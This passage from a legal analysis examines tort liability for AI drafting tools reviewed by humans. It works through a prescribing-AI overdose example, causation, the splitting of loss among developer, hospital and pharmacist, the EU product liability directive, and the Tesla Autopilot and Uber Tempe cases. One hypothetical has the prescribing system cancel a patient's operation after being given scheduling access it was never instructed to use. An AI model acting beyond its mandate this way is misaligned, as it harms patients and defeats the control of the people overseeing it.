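Suppose first that the pharmacist glances at the order for 50 milligrams and misses the error. The developer almost certainly remains liable, because a missed error is the most predictable way for a wrong draft to hurt someone. The pharmacist is also liable if a careful review would have caught it. The developer might not be liable if the pharmacist acted bizarrely, such as by approving hundreds of orders at once on the way home, but only if the developer had no reason to expect anything like it. A developer that included a button to approve every order in the queue would have had reason to expect it.

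If the pharmacist sees the figure of 50 and approves it anyway, the court will want to know why. The pharmacist might think the dose looks high but assume that the AI has found something in the patient's record. A developer of such a tool should expect this automation bias, so the approval probably does not end the developer's liability. If the pharmacist instead knows that the dose will injure the patient and approves it to avoid phoning the ward, the case is much closer to *McLaughlin*, and a court might well hold the pharmacist and the hospital solely liable. If the pharmacist wanted to injure the patient, the approval would very probably break the chain of causation.

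A log may show that the pharmacist closed a dose alarm before approving the order. If the alarm sounds for half of all orders, most of them harmless, closing it does not show that the pharmacist understood the danger to this patient, because the pharmacist may have stopped paying attention to alarms.

The pharmacist may also add a new error while editing the draft. Suppose the pharmacist corrects the dose from 50 milligrams to 5 but accidentally changes the instructions, so the ward injects a drug meant for swallowing. The wrong draft might still be a but-for cause, since the pharmacist would otherwise have had no reason to edit the order. But the draft was careless because it risked an overdose, and the injection is a different danger, which gives the developer a good argument under section 34. The patient could answer that people who correct mistakes sometimes make new ones, and that an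 awkward editing screen makes such errors more likely.

The developer's position is worse if part of the AI's error survives the review. If the AI drafts a dose of 50 instead of 5 and the pharmacist lowers it to 25, the patient still receives five times the proper dose. The drafted 50 probably influenced the choice of 25, and the injury is still an overdose. If the AI instead drafts 5 and the pharmacist types an extra zero, the developer doesn't need to argue superseding cause, because the draft was correct.

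In the last version, the AI drafts an order for 50 milligrams and attaches a warning that the dose is unusually high and someone should confirm it. The pharmacist reads and understands the warning but deletes it, and the nurse gives the drug without seeing it. This resembles the firemen handing over the heating blocks without their containers. The developer's case is the strongest of the four here, but it is weaker if the software attaches similar warnings to most orders and pharmacists routinely delete them to keep the queue moving. The developer could have made the warning impossible to remove, or withheld the order until someone entered a reason for the dose.

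### The argument that users were told to check

In most disputes the developer will point to its instructions. Tesla has made a similar argument about inattentive drivers. In the prescription example it has these steps:

1. The developer warned that drafts could be wrong and told pharmacists to check every order.
2. A pharmacist who followed the instruction would have caught this error.
3. The pharmacist had a professional duty to check and failed to do so.
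4. The developer was entitled to assume that pharmacists would do their duty.
5. The pharmacist's failure is therefore the only cause that counts in law.

The warning will usually be easy to prove, but its content and placement matter. A message beside the order saying that the AI sometimes misplaces decimal points tells the pharmacist what to look for. A sentence in the licence agreement is little help because the pharmacist has probably never seen it.

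The developer can blame an injury on a reviewer's failure to check only if checking would have caught the error, which is the but-for test again. In the 90% version of the detection-rate example, careful pharmacists still miss 20 errors. Those errors would injure patients even if every pharmacist followed the instruction, so the developer could not blame the injuries on pharmacists who ignored it.

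The pharmacist's breach of duty, even if undisputed, establishes only that the pharmacist is liable. Two people can be legally responsible for the same harm, so courts need rules for dividing responsibility between them.

The argument that a pharmacist's approval ends the developer's liability assumes that pharmacists will do their duty. Foreseeability concerns what people are likely to do, and an instruction to check drafts is only one influence on that. Someone who reviews hundreds of drafts and finds nearly all of them correct will tend to check less closely. A developer may have seen this in its own trials. It may also have advertised the tool as a way to save pharmacists' time, in which case it should expect them to approve drafts faster. If the developer knows that some pharmacists will miss errors, their inattention is one of the risks that make a wrong draft dangerous, and a pharmacist's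 fault does not by itself free the developer from liability.

English law on careless victims supports the same conclusion. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's examples of contributory negligence, which include a user who ignores an AI's warnings or does not intervene when errors first appear. Even when that user is the person harmed, the defence only reduces the damages. It would be odd if the same lapse by a pharmacist routinely left an innocent patient with no claim against the developer.

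The developer has a better argument about the standard of care. Even if a reviewer's inattention is predictable, the developer need not prevent every mistake at any cost. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* draws a comparison with the state's duty to motorists. Some drivers will predictably fall asleep or drive drunk, but a state need not redesign every road to protect them, although it may have to maintain the shoulder. A dose-range check is like maintaining the shoulder because it costs little and catches an obvious danger. The developer would have a stronger defence if preventing the error meant withholding useful drafts from thousands of other patients.

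The instruction to check may still lead a jury to put more of the fault on the pharmacist or the hospital and less on the developer. It may also bring the case close to *McLaughlin* if the warning was specific and the pharmacist read it, understood it and had time to act.

### Whether an AI's own act can free the humans

A superseding cause can be a force as well as a person's act, so a developer might argue that the AI's own behavior was the superseding cause. Some legal writers have suggested that a system that keeps learning after its sale could behave so unpredictably that its developers would no longer be liable. A hospital that chose its software carefully could make the same argument.

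According to Freshfields, the Taskforce considers an AI's autonomous acts closer in substance to human decisions, which often break the chain of causation. But when a human's decision breaks the chain, the victim can normally sue that human, whereas if an AI's decision broke it, there might be nobody left to sue. The Taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

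The phrase "acts of the kind" should prevent a developer from arguing that one particular output was too strange to foresee. New York's courts took a similar approach in *Derdiarian v. Felix*. A contractor had not properly secured a construction site, and a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, crashed into the site and knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court held that the contractor did not need to have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen, and left foreseeability to the jury. Likewise, nobody may be able to explain why the prescribing AI wrote 50 milligrams for this patient, but everyone involved could foresee that it would sometimes write a wrong dose.

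An act of a wholly different kind would be a harder case. Suppose the hospital also gave the system access to its scheduling software, and the system cancelled a patient's operation without being instructed to. The developer might say that nobody could have predicted that a prescribing tool would do this. The patient would reply that a reasonable developer would have tested what the system did with the extra access. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so failing to investigate does not help a company's defence.

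A California statute, section 1714.46, bars the same argument. The governor signed it as Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The ban applies to hospitals and pharmacists who use the prescribing system as well as to its developer.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with the defence that the bill closed off. It cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

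The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude all evidence about what an AI had done, even evidence relevant to causation or another party's fault. After a clarifying amendment in September 2025, the final text lets defendants present such evidence and raise any other affirmative defence.

A developer in California can therefore still argue that it tested the system properly and could not reasonably have foreseen the error, that the draft made no difference, or that the pharmacist's approval was a superseding cause. It may not argue that the AI's independence itself excuses the humans. Courts will have to separate that argument from the permitted one about foreseeability, and the two can sound alike when a developer says nobody could have expected what its system did.

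The statute may make things harder for reviewers. A defendant who cannot blame the AI still has a strong reason to blame another person, and the pharmacist's name is on the approval. The pharmacist can respond with evidence about the developer's testing and the hospital's twenty-second limit, but the developer and the hospital hold most of that evidence.

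## How courts divide a loss into shares

Suppose the court finds the developer, the hospital and the pharmacist all liable for the overdose, and rejects the argument that the pharmacist's approval ended the developer's liability. It still has to decide what percentage of the $1,000,000 each should pay, and who bears the shortfall if one of them cannot. In the United States a jury usually sets the percentages, and in England a judge does.

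American courts began dividing losses by percentage fairly late. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the California Supreme Court replaced that rule with one that "assesses liability in direct proportion to fault" (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Class 21*). Courts soon used the same method to divide losses among several defendants.

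### The factors behind a percentage

Section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) tells juries to consider how strongly each person's risky conduct was connected to the harm and the nature of that conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it, or intended the harm. The official commentary adds how far the person fell below the legal standard, the circumstances, and the person's abilities.

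Whether a party knew of the danger could change its share a good deal. A developer that saw misplaced decimal points in its own trials and sold the system anyway deserves a larger share than one whose careful tests found none. A hospital that ignored its pharmacists' complaints about the twenty-second limit is more at fault than one that never heard any. The limit also counts in the pharmacist's favour, because it made careful work difficult.

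The strength of the causal connection is harder to assess. The but-for test cannot rank the missing dose-range check, the short staffing and the careless approval if all three were necessary for the overdose. Strassfeld points out in *Causal Comparisons* that people can mean several things when they call one cause more important than another. One sensible reading compares how much each precaution would have reduced the risk. An automatic check would stop practically every tenfold overdose, whereas a careful pharmacist in the 90% version of the detection-rate example still misses one error in ten. On this reading, the developer's omission has a somewhat stronger connection to the harm.

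In England, section 2 of the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires judges to set a person's contribution at an amount that is "just and equitable having regard to the extent of that person's responsibility" for the damage. In practice, they weigh how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm, which they call "causative potency". The Act also lets a judge excuse a party from contributing or order one party to reimburse another in full. A hospital that was not careless itself, and is liable only because of its non-delegable duty, could therefore ask a careless developer for full reimbursement.

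Alexi's *Factors for assessing relative degrees of fault* quotes a longer list drawn up by judges in British Columbia, which includes the number and timing of each party's careless acts. The party who was careless first will usually be more at fault than one whose carelessness resulted from that first mistake. This would reduce nearly every reviewer's share, because the AI's error comes before the review. It could reduce that share too much, since a reviewer's job is to catch earlier mistakes, and a hospital may have paid for the review because it expected the software to make them.

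None of these lists gives a method for turning the factors into a number. Edelman observes in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* that judges routinely ask juries for percentages although the theory behind the practice is "little understood". Two juries could hear the same evidence about the overdose and one could assign the developer 30% and the other 50%, and an appeal court would probably let either figure stand. A Florida jury made this kind of judgement when it assigned 33% to Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025).

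### Comparing carelessness with a defect

Product liability makes the comparison harder, because a maker can be strictly liable for a defect without having been careless at all. It isn't obvious how a jury can weigh that liability against a pharmacist's carelessness, which can be slight or gross.

In *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that juries can reduce damages for a victim's fault even when the manufacturer is strictly liable. A driver had hit a metal fence, and the crash threw him out of the car and killed him. His family blamed a defective door latch, while the manufacturer pointed to evidence that he was drunk and had neither locked the door nor worn his shoulder harness. The majority acknowledged the objection that this compares apples with oranges, but thought a fair division of the loss mattered more than conceptual neatness. Justice Jefferson,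 dissenting in part, thought juries would only be guessing at each side's share.

A few months later, *Safeway Stores, Inc. v. Nest-Kart* applied the idea to two defendants. A shopping cart broke and injured a customer's foot. The jury found the supermarket both careless and strictly liable, and the cart's maker only strictly liable. It assigned 80% of the responsibility to the supermarket and 20% to the maker. The supermarket then persuaded the trial judge to split the loss equally, as California's contribution statute provided. The state's Supreme Court restored the jury's percentages.

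*Safeway* is close to a joint pipeline, because an organisation put someone else's defective product to use and failed to keep it safe. Safeway bore 80% of the loss, and a hospital in its position could face a similar share. But the case leaves open how large a share a jury should assign to a developer that was careful but sold a defective product. If the developer's lack of fault earns it a small share, most of the loss moves back to the hospital, and strict liability loses much of its purpose, which is to make the seller bear the cost of defects. If the jury ignores the developer's care, it is no longer comparing fault. The Restatement partly avoids this difficulty by referring to "responsibility" and to conduct that creates risk, since selling a dangerous tool creates a risk however carefully the company tested it.

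### The arithmetic when one party cannot pay

Suppose the jury assigns 40% to the developer for omitting the dose-range check, 35% to the hospital for its staffing, and 25% to the pharmacist for approving an obviously unusual dose. The shares are $400,000, $350,000 and $250,000. The hospital also pays the pharmacist's share because it is vicariously liable as employer, so it owes $600,000. An English employer may in principle reclaim such a payment from the careless employee but rarely does.

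If the developer can pay its $400,000, the patient recovers everything. If the developer is bankrupt, the patient's recovery depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the patient receives only $600,000, from the hospital. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any defendant. The hospital would have to pay it all here, and could then claim $400,000 from the bankrupt developer but would probably get little of it.

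England applies joint and several liability to parties who cause the same damage, but the rule varies among American states. Pennsylvania courts long followed the same rule as England, and *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes how a victim there could pursue one wrongdoer for the entire judgment but, once paid, could not claim again from the others. In 2011 the legislature restricted the rule, in most cases, to defendants with at least 60% of the fault. The hospital in the example would have exactly 60% if a court added the pharmacist's share to its own, and only 35% if it did not, so $400,000 could depend on whether the court combines the two shares.

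In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Suppose the developer is bankrupt, and the patient's loss is $600,000 in financial losses and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The hospital owes the whole $600,000 plus its 60% share of the $400,000, so the patient recovers $840,000.

| Rule | Patient recovers if the developer pays | Patient recovers if the developer is bankrupt |
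|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several for financial losses only | $1,000,000 | $840,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, all from the hospital |

Joint and several liability makes the solvent defendants cover the bankrupt party's share, which would otherwise fall on a patient with no fault. Critics usually object that a defendant with 5% of the fault can end up paying for everybody. But in a joint pipeline the hospital chose the developer, and it could have asked about the company's finances and insurance before signing the licence, which the patient had no chance to do.

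Several liability also gives the hospital a reason to blame the developer, because each percentage point of fault shifted to the developer reduces what the hospital pays, even if the developer is bankrupt. Many states allow juries to assign fault to companies that are not in court, so the patient's lawyer may have to defend the absent developer to keep the hospital's share high.

### Contribution and settlements

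If the hospital has paid the patient in full, it can claim a contribution of $400,000 from the developer, but the licence between the two companies may matter more than the court's percentages. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* that contract terms can prevent or limit a contribution claim. If the licence caps the developer's liability to the hospital at $100,000 for all claims, the hospital recovers $100,000 and bears $900,000, even though the court assigned its side only 60% of the responsibility.

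Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) predicts that AI supply chains will make contribution and indemnity claims more complex. The example has one developer, but a real developer may have bought its model from one company and its drug data from another, each under a separate licence with its own liability cap.

Settlements complicate the calculation further. Suppose the developer settles with the patient for $200,000 before trial, and the jury later assigns it 40% of the responsibility. Under the Restatement's preferred rule, the patient's claim against the hospital falls by the developer's whole share, so the hospital owes $600,000 and the patient receives $800,000 in total. Some states instead subtract only the $200,000 the developer paid, so the hospital owes $800,000 and the patient doesn't lose money by having settled for too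 little.

### The Shapley value

Economists have a formula for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players gain by acting together. Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez applied it to harm caused by several wrongdoers in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016). The method adds the parties one at a time, records how much extra harm each brings, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each party.

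Suppose the case involves only the developer and the pharmacist, not the hospital. The developer's wrong draft would have caused a $200,000 loss even if the pharmacist had been careful, because correcting the order would have delayed the patient's treatment. The pharmacist's carelessness would have caused no loss if the draft had been correct. Together, the two faults caused the $1,000,000 loss.

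If the developer comes first, it adds $200,000 and the pharmacist adds the remaining $800,000. If the pharmacist comes first, the pharmacist adds nothing and the developer adds $1,000,000. The developer's average is ($200,000 + $1,000,000)/2 = $600,000, and the pharmacist's is ($800,000 + $0)/2 = $400,000.

The shares always add up to the whole loss, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. A party who adds nothing to the loss in any order pays nothing, and two parties whose faults have the same effects pay the same. The formula also divides the loss in the kidney-results case, where neither failure passes the but-for test. Either failure alone would have injured the patient, so whichever party comes first in the order adds the whole loss and the other adds nothing. Each therefore owes half.

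Courts do not use the Shapley value, and it would be little help to them in most joint pipelines. If a wrong draft and a careless approval are both necessary for the injury and neither does any damage alone, the formula splits the loss in half, however careless the pharmacist was. The result also depends too much on how the parties are counted. For a $1 million loss, the developer owes $500,000 if the hospital and the pharmacist count as one party, but $333,333 if they count as two and all three faults are necessary, although nobody's conduct has changed.

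A court can fix the first problem by giving the parties different weights. In the calculation above, $800,000 of the loss arose only because both parties were careless, and the plain formula divides that part equally. A judge who thought the pharmacist twice as blameworthy as the developer could assign the pharmacist two thirds of it, or about $533,000. But the judge would still have to make the hardest part of the decision, which is choosing the weights by considering awareness, indifference and the other matters in section 8.

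The formula also requires evidence about losses that never happened. With three parties, a court must estimate the harm from each of seven combinations of faults. For example, it must work out what a careful pharmacist in an understaffed hospital would have done with a wrong draft. Experts could estimate some of these harms from detection rates, but a jury would still have to choose between their models. The method seems more useful for the parts of a dispute that are about quantities, such as separating the loss caused by the delay from the loss caused by the overdose.

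### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes the developer of a defective prescribing system strictly liable, because Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Under Article 13, the developer cannot reduce its liability to the victim by arguing that a third party's act or omission also helped to cause the damage. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce that liability.

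In the prescription example, the developer would owe the patient the full $1,000,000 even though the hospital and the pharmacist together bear 60% of the responsibility. The developer would then have to claim $600,000 from the hospital under national law on contribution. The patient need not wait for the dispute over percentages to be settled, and the developer rather than the patient bears the risk that the hospital cannot pay. Article 15 also stops a developer from using a contract to limit what it owes the patient, though the developer may still agree with the hospital about who finally bears the loss.

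The rule about third parties comes from the 1985 directive that this one replaces. It now plainly covers software, including software sold on the understanding that a professional will check its output.

The reviewer still matters in deciding whether the software is defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A developer will argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect drafts from a tool whose instructions tell pharmacists to check every order. The patient can answer that hurried review is a foreseeable use. Either argument could succeed. Lawyers will probably argue this all-or-nothing question with much of the evidence about the pharmacist that American lawyers would use to argue over percentage shares.

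Articles 9 and 10 make it easier for the patient to prove a claim. Once the patient has a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. A tenfold overdose might count as such a malfunction. The developer may rebut either presumption. It also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect, though countries may remove this defence.

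Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can waive by contract its right to reclaim compensation from that company. A medical developer could therefore end up paying for a defect in a start-up's component.

The new rules apply to products that companies first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026. A prescribing system that a hospital bought in 2025 will therefore generally stay under the old rules, though lawyers will have to argue about when an update turns old software into a new product.

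Many member states will miss the deadline of 9 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law. A late-summer count by the law firm Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria closed its public consultation in November, but the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

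If a country misses the deadline for adopting the directive, a patient there normally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but they cannot rewrite the law. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed easier conditions for presuming a defect than the directive sets, which may conflict with its ban on stricter or weaker national rules.

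CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same date, although it is outside the European Union. Great Britain does not have to, so a patient in Belfast could soon have a strict liability claim over a wrong dose, while a patient in Liverpool harmed by the same program would have only a negligence claim.

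## Driving: shares between an inattentive driver and the carmaker

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the most detailed example so far of a jury dividing a loss between a person who was supposed to supervise a machine and the company that built it. The driver was the reviewer, Tesla was the developer, and there was no separate deployer like the hospital in the prescription example. The driver owned the car, and Tesla's software determined where he could use automated steering and how closely it monitored his attention.

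### The crash in Key Largo

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which the two sides agreed on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot keeping the car in its lane and controlling its speed. The software limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to find it.

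The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It crossed the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. At 62 miles per hour, that is about 11 seconds, plenty of time to stop, so his carelessness easily passes the but-for test. He also admitted knowing that it was his job, not the car's, to respond to stop signs. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle in its way.

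Tesla's data showed that McGee had often been inattentive before. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car turned off automated steering for the rest of the trip, which the victims' experts called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many less than ten minutes apart. He could cancel one by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already struck out once and was one warning short of another strikeout.

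### The alleged defects

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot could be used on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. According to the owner's manual, automated steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, used "geofencing" to block its use on unsuitable roads. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers.

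The victims also criticised how the car monitored its driver. It checked for hands on the wheel but not for eyes on the road, and it let McGee cancel each strikeout by parking for a moment. The victims' expert, Alan Moore, said Tesla could have disabled automated steering for a week after three forced shutdowns. Under that rule, a driver with McGee's record would probably have lost the feature several times before the crash.

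Their weakest theory was that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the Tahoe. Tesla replied that it had designed emergency braking only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for harmless ones and cause a collision behind it. Geofencing and week-long suspensions pose no comparable danger, although they make the feature less convenient.

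The victims blamed Tesla's marketing for encouraging drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and federal regulators later called the name "Autopilot" misleading. In a Tesla survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. There was less evidence that any of this had influenced McGee. Nobody showed that he had seen the commercial, though he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving a Tesla hands-free.

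Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car. According to the law firm WSHB, she reasoned that Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it. She let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car defectively or failed to warn drivers adequately. The marketing evidence became important to the question of punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish a defendant.

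### Tesla's argument that the driver was the only cause

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. When the trial began, the company told NPR that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (WYSU, 2025). In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that McGee had kept a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and his foot on the accelerator. He drove that road every week and knew about the stop sign. On every earlier trip, the car had stopped there only because he braked.

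Tesla's best argument was about causation. People drop phones in every kind of car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of the victims' experts, admitted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without the system. If he would have looked down for just as long in an ordinary car, geofencing would not have prevented the crash, so the missing geofence fails the but-for test.

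However, automated steering makes it easier to keep looking down. A driver who is steering has to look up within a few seconds to stay on the road, but McGee's car was steering for him. Judge Bloom held that a jury could find it more likely than not that the design had made him complacent and that a better design would have kept him more attentive. The victims did not have to prove this with certainty.

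She also rejected the argument that McGee's admitted fault made him the sole cause, because Florida law allows an injury to have several proximate causes. The victims had argued that his conduct could be a superseding cause, and so free Tesla from liability, only if it was bizarre or extraordinary. McGee was reckless to stop watching the road, but that is hard to call extraordinary for a driver with 23 strikeouts.

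### How the jury reached $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's own losses at $70 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was 33% of each figure.

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
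| Benavides's parents | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 | $39,530,000 |
| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 | $46,900,000 |
| Total | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 | $86,430,000 |

Because Florida uses several liability, Tesla does not have to cover McGee's $86.43 million share. He had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant at the trial, so the amount they received for his share depended on that settlement.

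The jury then ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). That offer was more than Tesla's share of the compensation, so refusing it cost the company money only because of the punitive damages.

### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's request. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

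Business groups have supported the appeal. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the company made the product. It says that geofencing and driver-monitoring cameras were neither customary nor widely available in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It also warns that companies will stop adding safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

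Before trial, the victims replied on geofencing that General Motors was already using it. This shows that Tesla could have done the same, though not that every careful carmaker would have. The Chamber's warning about innovation also has limited force against this theory, because the victims were asking Tesla to make a feature it already sold work only on the roads named in its own manual.

Tesla may have a stronger argument about the form of the verdict. The jury did not specify which alleged defect it relied on. Tesla told Judge Bloom that, under Eleventh Circuit precedent, it should get a new trial if the evidence for even one of the defect theories was insufficient. If the appeals court applies that rule, it could order a new trial because the emergency braking theory is weak, even though the jury may have based its verdict on geofencing or driver monitoring.

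The punitive damages are more vulnerable than the 33% share. A Florida appeals court barred a driver's widow from seeking punitive damages from Tesla over another fatal crash in 2019 (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, relies on that decision, *Tesla v. Banner*, and argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a company followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than somebody else.

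The last of those reasons seems the least persuasive. McGee's 67% share means that he was more responsible than Tesla for this crash, but it does not measure how badly either party behaved on its own, and two parties can both be reckless. Judge Bloom allowed the claim for punitive damages because she thought a jury could find that Tesla had consciously disregarded a known danger.

Even if the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want it to apply a Florida cap of three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages is about $127.7 million, which would bring its total bill to about $170 million. Tesla argued after the trial that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one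 ratio, which would make the total about $85 million. Both calculations use only Tesla's share. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above the punitive award.

Tesla also complained that the jury heard too much about its handling of the car's data, and said Judge Bloom had found before trial that the company had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the victims that some of the crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher then recovered it.

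The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### When the injured person is the driver

The same percentages could have left McGee with nothing if he had been injured himself. If he had lost $1,000,000, a few states, including California and New York, would let him recover Tesla's 33%, or $330,000. Most states bar a claim by anyone who bears more than half of the fault, and some also bar it at exactly half. A handful, including Alabama, still bar anyone who was even slightly careless. Florida would have allowed McGee his $330,000 in 2019, but in 2023 it began barring claims by people more than 50% at fault.

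Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most states, a carmaker found 33% responsible for the driver's death would owe the driver's family nothing. If the same crash killed a pedestrian, the carmaker would owe the pedestrian's family a third of their loss or, under joint and several liability, possibly all of it.

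Tesla has also won a trial outright. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case, which ended in California in October 2023 and was the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver, Micah Lee, had been drinking before his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

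The California jury found that the car had no manufacturing defect, by a vote of 9 to 3 according to Reuters, so it never assigned percentages of fault. The passengers also received nothing from Tesla, although nobody blamed them for the crash. A manufacturing defect is a fault in the individual car. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom dismissed that kind of claim, and the victims won by challenging the design shared by every car of the type. Jurors can more easily connect a bad design to a driver's inattention, because they can consider how the product affects its users.

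### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. Uber developed the system, deployed it, and employed Vasquez, the human reviewer.

The NTSB's 2019 report found failures by all of them. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each change discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. When it detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay the engineers had added to prevent false alarms.

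Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, rarely checked recordings that showed whether operators were paying attention, and did too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The investigators criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

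Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez differently. In 2019 a county attorney said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The next year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no jury ever divided the loss. If one had, Vasquez's share would have mattered little to the family, because Uber was vicariously liable for her as her employer. A criminal court, by contrast, cannot convict a person of 40% of an offence, and proving a crime against a company usually requires more than showing that its managers made bad decisions. Vasquez became a common example of what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control,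 although Vasquez did have some control because she could have watched the road.

### Inattention that the product encourages

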